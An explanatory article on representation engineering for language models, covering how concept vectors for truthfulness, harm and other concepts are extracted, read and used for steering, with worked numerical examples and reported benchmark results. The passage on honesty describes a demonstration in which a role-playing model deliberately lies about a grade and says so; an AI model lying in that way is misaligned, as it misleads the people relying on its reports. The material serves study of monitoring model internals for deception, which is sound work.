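# Representation engineering for detecting hallucination, bias and harmful responses in language models

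## What does it mean to read and steer a model's internal representations?

Representation engineering is a set of methods for reading high-level concepts, such as truthfulness or harmfulness, from the numbers inside a language model, and for changing those numbers to see how the model's behaviour responds. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described it as an emerging area, and by 2025 *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers. Some researchers call it "activation engineering" or "activation steering". Wehner and colleagues use "representation engineering" only for methods that change behaviour, whereas Zou and colleagues treat reading as one of the field's two main areas.

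When a model writes a false sentence, its internal numbers may carry some sign that the sentence is false. If they do, a safety monitor could catch errors that nobody could spot from the text alone.

### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A tokeniser splits a prompt such as "The cat" into tokens and looks up an ID number for each. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), the ID for "cat" is 1777. The model then replaces each ID with a vector, a long list of numbers, from a table learned during training, and adds information about the token's position in the prompt.

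These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for one model, Gaperon: 32 layers, and 4,096 numbers for each token. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "cat" can pick up something from "The" or, in a longer prompt, from a name forty words back. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both blocks compute an update and add it to the vector already there. For the vector *h* at one position:

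- after attention, *h*₁ = *h* + (what attention gathered from this position and earlier ones)
- after the feed-forward block, *h*₂ = *h*₁ + (what that block computed from *h*₁)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

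A model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Unlike the weights, which stay the same after training, activations depend on the prompt. For a 100-token prompt, a model of Gaperon's size produces about 13 million numbers in the residual stream alone (32 layers × 100 tokens × 4,096 dimensions), and representation engineering methods have to find a concept among them.

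After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For "The cat", tokens such as "sleeps" and "jumps" might get high probabilities. The system picks one, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process. It uses only the vector at the last position to make this choice. That position is also the only one with access to the whole prompt, because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. Many methods therefore record activations there.

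### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might correspond to a direction comes from older work on word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors gave sensible results. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". Adding the same vector seemed to lead from any male word to its female counterpart.

Word vectors of that kind are the same in every sentence, which limits what they can represent. Braun gives the example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", where the toxicity of "idiot" depends on the words around it. Truthfulness is an even clearer case, since no single word is true or false. Activations in a transformer depend on context, so they can in principle represent concepts that apply to a whole statement.

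According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector. If *v* is a concept vector and *h* is an activation, their dot product *h*·*v* (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how strongly the concept is present.

There are reasons to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that every layer takes its input from the residual stream through one linear operation and adds its output back through another, so directions are a convenient way to pass information from one layer to the next. Braun adds that transformers regularly rescale their activations, which changes a vector's length and may favour storing information in its direction. A model also doesn't need a separate dimension for each concept. *How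 Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that the number of features a model can store and access linearly could be exponential in its number of neurons.

Packing many concepts into the same space makes their directions overlap. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that changing one concept may therefore shift others. The same problem appeared earlier in word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" came out near "nurse" because the direction for gender had become mixed up with the one for profession.

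All of this remains an assumption, and it sometimes fails. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and some arrange numbers in a spiral when doing two-digit addition. The weak version has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can always say that the hypothesis doesn't cover the feature in question.

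How well a direction captures a concept depends on the test questions, how often the concept appears in training text, and how the concept is defined. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogy questions but fell below 30% on a larger set. In transformers, relations that appear often in training text, such as country and capital, tend to be linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, do not. A model trained on the board game Othello had a direction for a slightly different concept from the one a human would try first. Linear classifiers that used its activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, but classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

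Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. This demanding standard seems right. Someone who finds a "truthfulness direction" in the fifteenth layer of one model, using one set of true and false sentences, has not yet shown that it holds for other layers, models or sentences. Theory doesn't establish the broader claim either, because the existing proofs cover only the final layer. Experiments tend to find the cleanest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

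### Reading and steering

Reading means estimating from activations whether, or how strongly, a concept is present. The dot product above is the simplest method. Steering means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of the concept vector, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. To find *v*, researchers commonly run the model on contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the concept. They might instruct the model to be honest in one prompt and to lie in the other, then work out how the activations differ.

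Reading alone establishes a correlation, because a concept may be readable from the activations without affecting what the model writes next. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Steering tests whether the model uses it. If adding the vector changes behaviour in the expected way, there is stronger evidence that the model relies on that direction.

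The best direction for reading is not necessarily the best for steering, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A reading direction is a set of weights to apply to an activation, and a steering vector is a displacement to add to one. If we double the scale of one coordinate, displacements along it double, but the weight on it must halve to keep the reading the same. Although a computer stores both as lists of the same length, treating them as the same object requires a further assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in activation space.

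Zou and colleagues described representation engineering as a top-down approach. It involves choosing a concept that people care about, such as honesty, and looking for patterns of activity that represent it across a population of neurons. They contrasted this with mechanistic interpretability, a bottom-up approach in which researchers start with individual neurons and the circuits that connect them and try to reverse-engineer the computation. The comparison comes from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between particular neurons and another through patterns of activity across many neurons.

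They argued against relying on circuits for two reasons. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that finding a circuit takes a great deal of manual work. The second is that circuits probably cannot explain a network completely even in principle, because networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This argument is weaker, since a network could survive such damage by having spare circuits. The top-down approach is also limited, because researchers using it can only look for concepts somebody has thought to name. Braun notes that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, developed strategies unfamiliar to human experts, and language models may have unfamiliar abstractions too.

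The two camps have grown closer. Sparse autoencoders came out of the bottom-up tradition, but they also produce directions that can be used for steering. These networks learn, without labels, to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in conversation.

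Most of the techniques used in representation engineering are older than the term. They include word-vector arithmetic and linear probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio used linear probes to study intermediate layers in the 2010s. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that corresponded to truth. They did this without labelled examples, by looking for directions that gave logically consistent answers to a statement and its negation. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden layers to judge whether a statement was true, and Li and colleagues edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful.

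### Hallucination, bias and harm

A hallucination is output that reads as fact but is false or has no support in the material the model was meant to rely on. An invented court case is a common example. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people based on a characteristic, such as gender or race, that should not matter in that context. A harmful request asks for help with something likely to injure people, such as making a weapon. A harmful response provides that help or is itself abusive. Requests and responses need separate treatment because a model may refuse a harmful request or give a harmful answer to an innocent one.

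Hallucination also raises the distinction between truthfulness and honesty. Following earlier work, Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it internally represents as true. An honest model can therefore say something false if its picture of the world is mistaken, and a dishonest model can say something true that it represents as false.

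In one demonstration, the model plays a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must now report his own grade, a D-. When asked what it would tell the teacher, the model answers D-. When told that it must avoid a bad grade, it answers B+ and says that this is a lie, so the false answer plainly does not come from ignorance. But the model was playing a role, and few real cases include such an admission. Usually the only evidence for what a model "believes" is a direction in its internal representations that separates true statements from false ones in some dataset. That direction might instead track something that correlates with truth, such as how often people repeat a claim.

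### Access and scores

White-box access lets researchers read and, where needed, change a model's activations or weights, while black-box access lets them only send text and receive output. Some services offer slightly more than black-box access by also returning the probabilities of the tokens they produce. Steering requires white-box access. Bartoszcze and colleagues say that researchers can also apply a form of reading to black-box models, to predict overall performance or detect harmful versions. Without activations to record, such a method has to work from outputs.

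Three scores recur in the evidence on detection. Accuracy is the share of all cases a detector gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the detector's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it catches), so it is low if either is low. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

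Detection metrics can give very different results. Suppose 50 answers in 1,000 are hallucinations. A detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 95%. A second detector raises 80 alarms and catches 40 of the 50 hallucinations. Its accuracy is also 95%, because its 40 false alarms and 10 misses add up to 50 errors. However, the first detector's F1 score is 0, while the second's is about 0.62. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular alarm threshold, which makes it handy for comparing methods but less informative about how a method would perform in use, where somebody has to choose a threshold.

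An early result from Zou and colleagues shows why both internals and access matter. They tested Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared three ways of getting an answer. The first took the option the model gave the highest probability, the second asked the model to rate each option's truthfulness in words and weighted the ratings by their probabilities, and the third read a truthfulness direction from the model's activations.

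| Model size (parameters) | Most probable option | Asking for a rating | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The ranges cover three different sets of example texts used to find the direction. For the smallest model, reading the activations revealed a great deal that asking did not. Asking differently closed most of the gap for the largest model and nearly all of it for the middle one. The case for representation engineering depends on what a model's internals reveal that its outputs do not, and on whether a better prompt could reveal the same things. The table raises both questions, though it covers only one benchmark and models from 2023.

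## How is a concept extracted from a model's activations?

To find a concept vector, researchers need texts in which the concept varies, a position in each text at which to record activations, and a rule for turning those activations into a direction. Researchers usually name methods after the rule. The texts and the position get less attention, although they can determine whether a method works.

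### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT) in 2023 as a baseline. As in a brain scan, researchers present a stimulus to the language model, record its activations, and then fit a separate model to the recordings.

The stimulus is text that has more or less of the concept, such as a true or a false statement. It goes into a template that makes the concept relevant to what the model must predict next. For truthfulness, the template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following", gives the statement, and breaks off after "The amount of truthfulness is", so the model must predict a word that depends on how truthful the statement is. Getting a clear response seems to depend largely on the template. Zou and colleagues found that vivid stimuli alone did not guarantee one, while unlabelled stimuli, or ones that the model had written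 itself, were effective inside the template.

Lying is something a model does, not a property of text it reads, so it needs a different template. The researchers run the same instruction and response through the model twice, once with a prompt that calls for the behaviour and once with a reference prompt that doesn't.

Zou and colleagues next record the model's activations, by default at the last token of the template, just before the model's prediction. They also tried the tokens of the concept word itself ("truth", "ful", "ness"). For a behaviour such as lying, they record at every token of the response, because the model has to keep up the behaviour as it writes. A 50-token answer yields 50 activations under each prompt.

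Finally, they fit a linear model. They group the stimuli into pairs, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale each difference to length one. Then they apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. That direction is the concept vector *v*. To read a new activation *h*, they normalise it in the same way as the training data and compute the score:

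- score = *h*·*v*

Subtraction removes whatever the two stimuli have in common, such as the wording of the template. If truthfulness is the main thing that still varies, PCA will find it. Contrast pairs make this more likely, but Zou and colleagues often got satisfactory results from random pairs. Between 5 and 128 stimuli were typically enough.

Zou and colleagues describe Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) as unsupervised, but it does need a very small number of labels. Its principal component analysis (PCA) step uses none, but PCA can't determine which direction along the axis it finds corresponds to "more truthful", since *v* and −*v* fit the data equally well. Zou and colleagues use labels to choose the sign. They also use a few labelled examples to choose the layer, 25 of them in one version of their TruthfulQA test.

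A bigger weakness of PCA is that the largest source of variation may not be the concept. If the true statements in a small sample happen to be longer than the false ones, PCA may find a direction for length. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average for similar reasons. When they drew the stimuli at random from a set of exam questions, accuracy on TruthfulQA for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across 15 runs.

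LAT can be accurate when the stimuli isolate the concept well. With 50 training pairs, a LAT direction correctly identified the more probable of two events 92.6% of the time and the riskier of two 90.7% of the time. LAT averaged 82% accuracy on six language-understanding datasets, compared with 69% for Burns and colleagues' 2022 method, which is based on logical consistency. That comparison used DeBERTa, an older kind of model that processes text but does not generate it.

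### Difference in means

With labelled examples, researchers can compute the difference in means by subtracting the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. This method doesn't require the concept to be the largest source of variation in the activations.

Suppose a model's activations had two numbers each instead of several thousand, and we recorded six of them:

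- with the concept: (3, 1), (4, 2), (5, 0)
- without the concept: (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 0)

The average activation is (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the concept vector *v* = (3, 0). Its second entry is zero because the second number has the same average in both groups.

Suppose the model processes a new text and produces the activation (3, 2). Its score is 3×3 + 2×0 = 9. A natural threshold is 7.5, the score of (2.5, 1), the point halfway between the two averages. Since 9 is above 7.5, we read the concept as present. The threshold also correctly separates the six original activations, since those with the concept score 9, 12 and 15, and those without it score 3, 0 and 6. A score is meaningful only relative to the threshold, because doubling *v* would raise the new activation's score to 18 and the threshold to 15.

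LAT finds the same direction here, but only if the differences between pairs don't all point the same way. If we pair (3, 1) with (1, 1), (4, 2) with (0, 2) and (5, 0) with (2, 0), the differences are (2, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 0). Scaled to length one, all three become (1, 0). PCA normally starts by subtracting the average, which would leave three zero vectors and no direction to find. Reversing the middle difference gives (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which vary along the first coordinate. Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference when they extract behaviours such as lying. For concepts, random pairing has a similar effect, because some pairs run from true to false and others from false to true.

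### Logistic probes

A logistic probe needs the same labels as difference in means but uses them differently. It has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, plus a constant *b*, and it computes a probability that the concept is present:

- *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant until *p* is close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for examples without it. The weights can then serve as a concept vector.

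In the two-dimensional example, a probe would find a pattern that difference in means misses. The two coordinates add up to 2 for every activation without the concept, and to 4, 6 and 5 for those with it. A probe trained for long enough, with no penalty on large weights, moves towards the direction (1, 1), which puts a wider gap between the groups than (3, 0) does. Its threshold would be a sum of 3. The new activation (3, 2) sums to 5, so the probe also classifies the concept as present. The two methods disagree about an activation of (2, 3). Difference in means classifies the concept as absent, because the score of 6 is below 7.5, while the probe classifies it as present, because the sum of 5 is above 3.

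On its own, the second coordinate carries no information about the concept, because it takes the values 0, 1 and 2 in both groups. The probe uses it to cancel noise in the first coordinate. That helps with reading, but (1, 1) could be a poor steering vector, because adding it to an activation also raises the second coordinate, which does not change with the concept. This is a second reason, besides the one about scale that Yao and colleagues gave, why the best direction for reading may differ from the best one for steering.

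A probe's flexibility also makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce. With 200 examples and 4,096 coordinates, a probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that the model represents the concept. Researchers have to test the probe on examples it has not seen, preferably from a different source. Difference in means can also pick up accidental differences between two groups, but it does not tune thousands of weights to fit them.

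### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a large collection of activations without any labels. It has an encoder, which turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from them:

- *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *f*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *d*₁ is its direction. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and keeps most strengths at zero. Each direction *d* is a candidate concept vector.

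Unsupervised methods extract features without labels, but researchers then need labels to find out which feature, if any, corresponds to the concept of interest. They can name a feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active, or check which feature best separates labelled examples. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, call isolating specific concepts such as harmfulness the main challenge for these methods. Their co-author Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan compares the approach to fishing for a single species with a big net, in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

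The comparison is fair for a researcher who already knows what to look for, but a big net is better for someone who doesn't.

### Recursive feature machines

Difference in means and logistic probes assume that moving along one direction always makes the concept more likely. Beaglehole and colleagues relax this assumption by using a recursive feature machine (RFM). An RFM first fits a nonlinear predictor to labelled activations. It then finds the directions in activation space that most affect the predictions and uses them to fit a better predictor.

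The predictor relies on a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two activations are. Beaglehole and colleagues use a Laplace kernel with a Mahalanobis distance:

- *K*(*x*, *z*) = exp(−√((*x* − *z*)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *z*)) / *L*)

The matrix *M* determines how much a difference in each direction counts. Similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls with distance at a rate set by *L*. At the start *M* is the identity matrix, so the square root is the ordinary distance between the two points. In the example above, (3, 1) and (1, 1) are 2 apart. If *L* is also 2, their similarity is e^−1, or about 0.37.

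The RFM then repeats two steps.

1. **Kernel ridge regression.** The predictor for a new activation *z* is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training activations: *f*(*z*) = *α*₁*K*(*z*, *x*₁) + … + *α*ₙ*K*(*z*, *x*ₙ). The weights have an exact solution, *α* = (*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*y*, where *K* is the table of similarities between all the training activations and *y* is the list of labels. The ridge term *λ* is a small number that stops the predictor from chasing every label exactly. With *λ* at zero, it reproduces the training labels.

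2. **The average gradient outer product (AGOP).** The gradient of *f* at a training activation is a list of how much the prediction would change if each coordinate rose slightly. Multiplying this list by itself as an outer product gives a square matrix, and averaging these matrices over all the training activations gives the new *M*:

   *M* = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*xᵢ*) ∇*f*(*xᵢ*)ᵀ

Suppose there were only two training activations, with gradients of (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0). The top-left entry of the new *M* would be the average of 0.4² and 0.2², which is 0.1, and the other entries would be zero. Under this *M*, the distance between (3, 1) and (3, 9) is zero, because they differ only in a coordinate that did not affect the predictions, so the next round of regression would treat them as identical. Real gradients are less simple, but each round still shifts the measure of similarity towards the directions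 that matter for the concept.

The RFM averages the outer products of the gradients because the gradients themselves can cancel. If a concept is present at middling values of some coordinate and absent at both extremes, the gradient is positive on one side and negative on the other, and the average could be near zero. The outer product multiplies each gradient by itself, so opposite signs don't cancel and the average still reveals the direction. But this also removes the sign, so the RFM, like PCA, finds only an axis, and someone must use the labels to decide which end means more of the concept.

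After the last round, Beaglehole and colleagues take the top eigenvectors of *M* as concept vectors. The first is the direction to which the predictions were most sensitive on average, and the others are the next most important directions at right angles to it. Having several vectors helps when a single direction can't describe a concept. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and two eigenvectors could identify the plane of that circle.

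One method trains a separate recursive feature machine (RFM) at every layer and combines the results. At each layer, it computes the dot product of the last token's activation with each of that layer's concept vectors. It then trains a final predictor on the scores from all layers, using either linear regression or another RFM. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, using one concept vector per layer gives the final predictor 32 inputs instead of the 131,072 values in the original activations.

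Every training prompt needs a label, but the prompts don't have to come in pairs. Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 prompts per concept. For concepts that come in degrees, the labels can be graded, such as the number of stars in a product review. In their hallucination tests, the best activation-based detector on every dataset used an RFM, though it sometimes beat logistic regression with the same pooling by only a very small margin.

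### The 512-concept study

The same group used RFMs in a much larger study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which *Science* published in February 2026. MIT News lists the 512 concepts under five classes:

- fears, such as of marriage, insects or buttons
- experts, such as a medievalist or a social influencer
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- a preference for a place, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
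- personas, such as Ada Lovelace or Neil deGrasse Tyson

Researchers can cover so many concepts because labeling the prompts takes almost no work. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) ask the model for its thoughts on a series of general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts also include a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." Prompts with the prefix are labeled 1, and those without it are labeled 0. To study the fear of insects instead, the researchers only have to change the prefix. Davarmanesh and colleagues used 400 statements, while MIT News describes 100 prompts with the concept and 100 without it for "conspiracy theorist".

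These labels are easy to obtain, but they show what the prompt contained, not what the model represented. A model told to personify someone afraid of marriage differs from an uninstructed one in at least two ways: its context mentions marriage and fear, and it is playing a role. The vector for fear of marriage may therefore include a role-playing component that it shares with the vector for fear of insects. A better comparison might give the other half of the prompts a different role, so that subtraction could remove what the roles have in common.

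UC San Diego Today's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the team's conclusion that "the models know more than they express in responses". The benchmark by itself is weak support for that claim. Its training prompts explicitly tell the model to express each concept, so these are mostly concepts that a model can express when asked. The study does show that one recipe can extract hundreds of unrelated concepts with hardly any manual work. But hallucination is quite different from fears and personas, because no prefix can make half of the answers false in the same way as a model's own mistakes.

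### Choosing the token and the layer

Llama 3.1's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. These tokens have nothing to do with marriage or Boston, but attention can carry information to all four from the rest of the prompt, so any of them is a reasonable place to record activations. The *Science* study always used the marker that closes the header.

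Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the extraction on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the same RFM, prompts and 512 concepts, changing only the token. They then counted how many concepts they could steer, meaning that the model's responses took on the concept.

| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 73% |
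| Places | 77% | 7% | 20% | 23% | 78% |
| Personas | 46% | 25% | 63% | 33% | 63% |
| Experts | 36% | 14% | 55% | 34% | 79% |
| Moods | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Average | 61% | 27% | 49% | 40% | 78% |

Extracting the concept two tokens further left raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to about 75%, but the same change would have lowered it for moods from 99% to 73%. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar trend with difference in means, PCA, linear regression and logistic regression, so the RFM is not the cause. A researcher who had tried only the closing marker might have wrongly concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears, so negative results in this field deserve a good deal of suspicion.

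With four tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³², or about 18 billion billion, ways to choose one token per layer, which is too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the prefix. They reason that a token that attends strongly to "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" probably carries a lot of the concept. This raised the average to 78%. Choosing the token whose activations differed most with and without the prefix worked less well, perhaps because a prefix also changes things unrelated to the concept, such as the position of every later token.

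Two further changes brought the total to about 95% for this model. One replaces the labels 1 and 0 with a measure of how strongly the token attends to the prefix, because the prefix may have little effect in some prompts. The other restricts steering to the layers where attention to the prefix is higher than expected by chance. The gains are large, but they were measured on the same benchmark with the same scoring as in the *Science* study, and one of the three researchers worked on both studies. The technique also requires a prefix, so it doesn't directly help with detecting hallucinations, where the two classes are correct and incorrect answers to ordinary questions.

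The choice of token affects reading as well as steering. Zou and colleagues tested whether a misleading hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is low", would reduce LAT's accuracy. On a task about how pleasant different situations are, the hint lowered accuracy for the smallest Llama 2 chat model from 79.2% to 67.8% when they read activations at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% when they read them at the word "happiness" in the template. This may be because activations at the last token also encode what the model is about to output, including the hint's effect on it.

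Accuracy can drop more when activations are read at the concept word than at the last token. This happened with the largest model on a set of exam questions, where accuracy at the final piece of "truthfulness" fell from 71.9% to 51.3%. The drop was about half as large one piece earlier, from 70.8% to 60.6%.

Accuracy also depends on the layer used. Zou and colleagues got high accuracy from activations at the concept word in the middle layers, and at the last token in the middle and later layers. The effect of layer varies with the model's training. In the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, truthfulness remained easy to detect through almost all the middle and late layers, but in the base version, which had not been trained for conversation, accuracy often fell in the later layers.

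Researchers usually pick the layer that does best on a small validation set. Picking it on the test set instead can easily overstate results. In one of Zou and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiments with the 13-billion-parameter model, the layer chosen by validation gave 54.2% accuracy, while the layer that did best on the test set gave 64.2%. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing how the layer was chosen for each.

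Beaglehole and colleagues avoid choosing a single layer by pooling all of them. Pooling gives the final predictor more parameters to fit, which may not help when there are few examples. On their smallest hallucination dataset, the best single layer did at least as well as any pooled version.

### Do the simpler methods do worse?

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares SAEs, LAT, probes, difference in means and several other methods on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Methods based on representations, notably difference in means, were best at detecting concepts, while ordinary prompting beat all the other methods at steering. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

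Difference in means only subtracts two averages, but it can detect a concept better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a large network trained on a huge number of activations. Difference in means works directly from examples of the concept. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and nothing in that objective rewards having one feature for each concept a person might name. The SAE might split "harmful request" into separate features for weapons, drugs and threatening language, none of which would detect the whole concept well.

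Defenders of SAEs can reply that the comparison depends on how someone selects the feature. A feature chosen by its written description may be the wrong one, and searching all the features with labelled examples might find a better one or a useful combination. This is a reasonable objection to treating AxBench as conclusive evidence of what SAEs contain, but a weaker argument for using them as detectors, because someone with enough labelled examples to search thousands of features can also compute two averages in seconds. An SAE would then need to offer something else, such as showing which more specific features lie behind an alarm.

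AxBench tests general concepts, and a method that detects a text's subject may still fail to detect whether the text is true. AxBench also leaves out the RFM. In their hallucination tests, Beaglehole and colleagues compared the RFM with linear regression, logistic regression and LAT, but not with difference in means. Neither comparison therefore shows whether the RFM detects hallucinations better than difference in means, which is a simpler method.

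## How does steering test what a concept vector does?

A concept vector may identify false statements very accurately without affecting the model's output, just as a barometer predicts storms but turning its needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

This can happen in at least two ways. One layer may add information to the residual stream that no later layer uses. The vector may also mix the direction that the model uses with others that merely improve the prediction, as the logistic probe did in the two-number example. More labelled examples won't reveal either problem, because they only give a more precise estimate of how well the vector predicts.

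### Four tests

Zou and colleagues set out four kinds of experiment:

- Correlation: check how well the vector predicts the concept on new examples, including examples from a different source.
- Manipulation: strengthen or suppress the direction and compare the model's behaviour with an unaltered run. A difference is evidence of a causal effect.
- Termination: remove the direction and measure how far performance drops, as neuroscientists do when they study brain lesions. A drop suggests that the model needs the direction.
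- Recovery: remove the concept completely, put back only this direction, and see how much performance returns. Geneticists run similar "rescue" experiments. If performance returns, the direction is sufficient.

Recovery experiments are probably the hardest to do properly, because researchers must first remove the concept from everywhere the model stores it, including places nobody has found. Zou and colleagues mostly ran correlation and manipulation experiments.

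In one experiment, they compared several ways of finding a vector for utility (how pleasant a situation is) in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They ran every test except recovery. For correlation, they tested whether the vector could be used to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. They then used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether adding the vector had produced the more positive text. For termination, they removed the vector's direction and measured the drop in accuracy.

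Logistic regression predicted best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The vector from a method called prompt difference predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, perhaps because the model holds the same information in other directions. Difference in means did best overall. PCA and k-means clustering, neither of which needs labels, also had strong effects in all three tests.

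The manipulation test was rather lenient because it used sentiment as a stand-in for utility. A vector that only made the model's prose more cheerful would have passed.

### Adding, amplifying and removing a direction

There are several ways to change an activation *h* with a concept vector *v*. Zou and colleagues use three:

- addition: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*, where a negative *α* subtracts the vector
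- the piece-wise operation: *h*′ = *h* + sign(*h*·*v*)*v*
- projection: *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²)*v*

If the activation is (3, 2) and the vector is (1, 0), which has length one, their dot product is 3. Subtracting 2 times the vector gives (1, 2). The piece-wise operation adds the vector once because the dot product is positive, giving (4, 2). Projection subtracts the vector 3 times, which removes everything along it and leaves (0, 2). None of the operations changes the second number, because the vector's second number is 0.

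A second activation, (−1, 2), lies on the other side of zero and shows the differences more clearly. Adding −2 along the vector gives (−3, 2), the piece-wise operation gives (−2, 2), and projection gives (0, 2) again. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, the piece-wise operation pushes the two sides further apart, and projection gives all activations the same value along the vector. Addition therefore suits manipulation, and projection suits termination.

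Projection sets the component along the vector to zero, which may not be its value when the concept is absent. In the earlier example with six activations, those without the concept averaged 1 in the first coordinate, so setting that coordinate to 0 goes too far. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods, including ACE, which removes the component along the vector and then adds back the average component from examples without the concept. In the earlier example, ACE would turn both (3, 2) and (−1, 2) into (1, 2).

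### Contrast vectors and LoRRA

A vector from LAT is the same for every input. Zou and colleagues suspected that this made it a weak tool for control, so they also tried contrast vectors, which they compute separately for each input. They run the input through the model twice, once with an instruction such as "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations during the run that produces the output.

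Changing an early layer also alters the later ones, so contrast vectors computed beforehand no longer fit when several layers are changed at once. The method therefore starts with the earliest of these layers and changes each one before computing the contrast vector for the next. This takes more than three times the computation of an ordinary run.

Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves that computation into training. It freezes the original weights and attaches small trainable matrices, called adapters, to the attention blocks. "Low-rank" means each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. An adapter of rank 8 for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

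For each training question and answer, the original model supplies a neutral activation *h* and a contrast vector *c*. These define a target for each chosen layer:

- target = *h* + *αc* + *βv*

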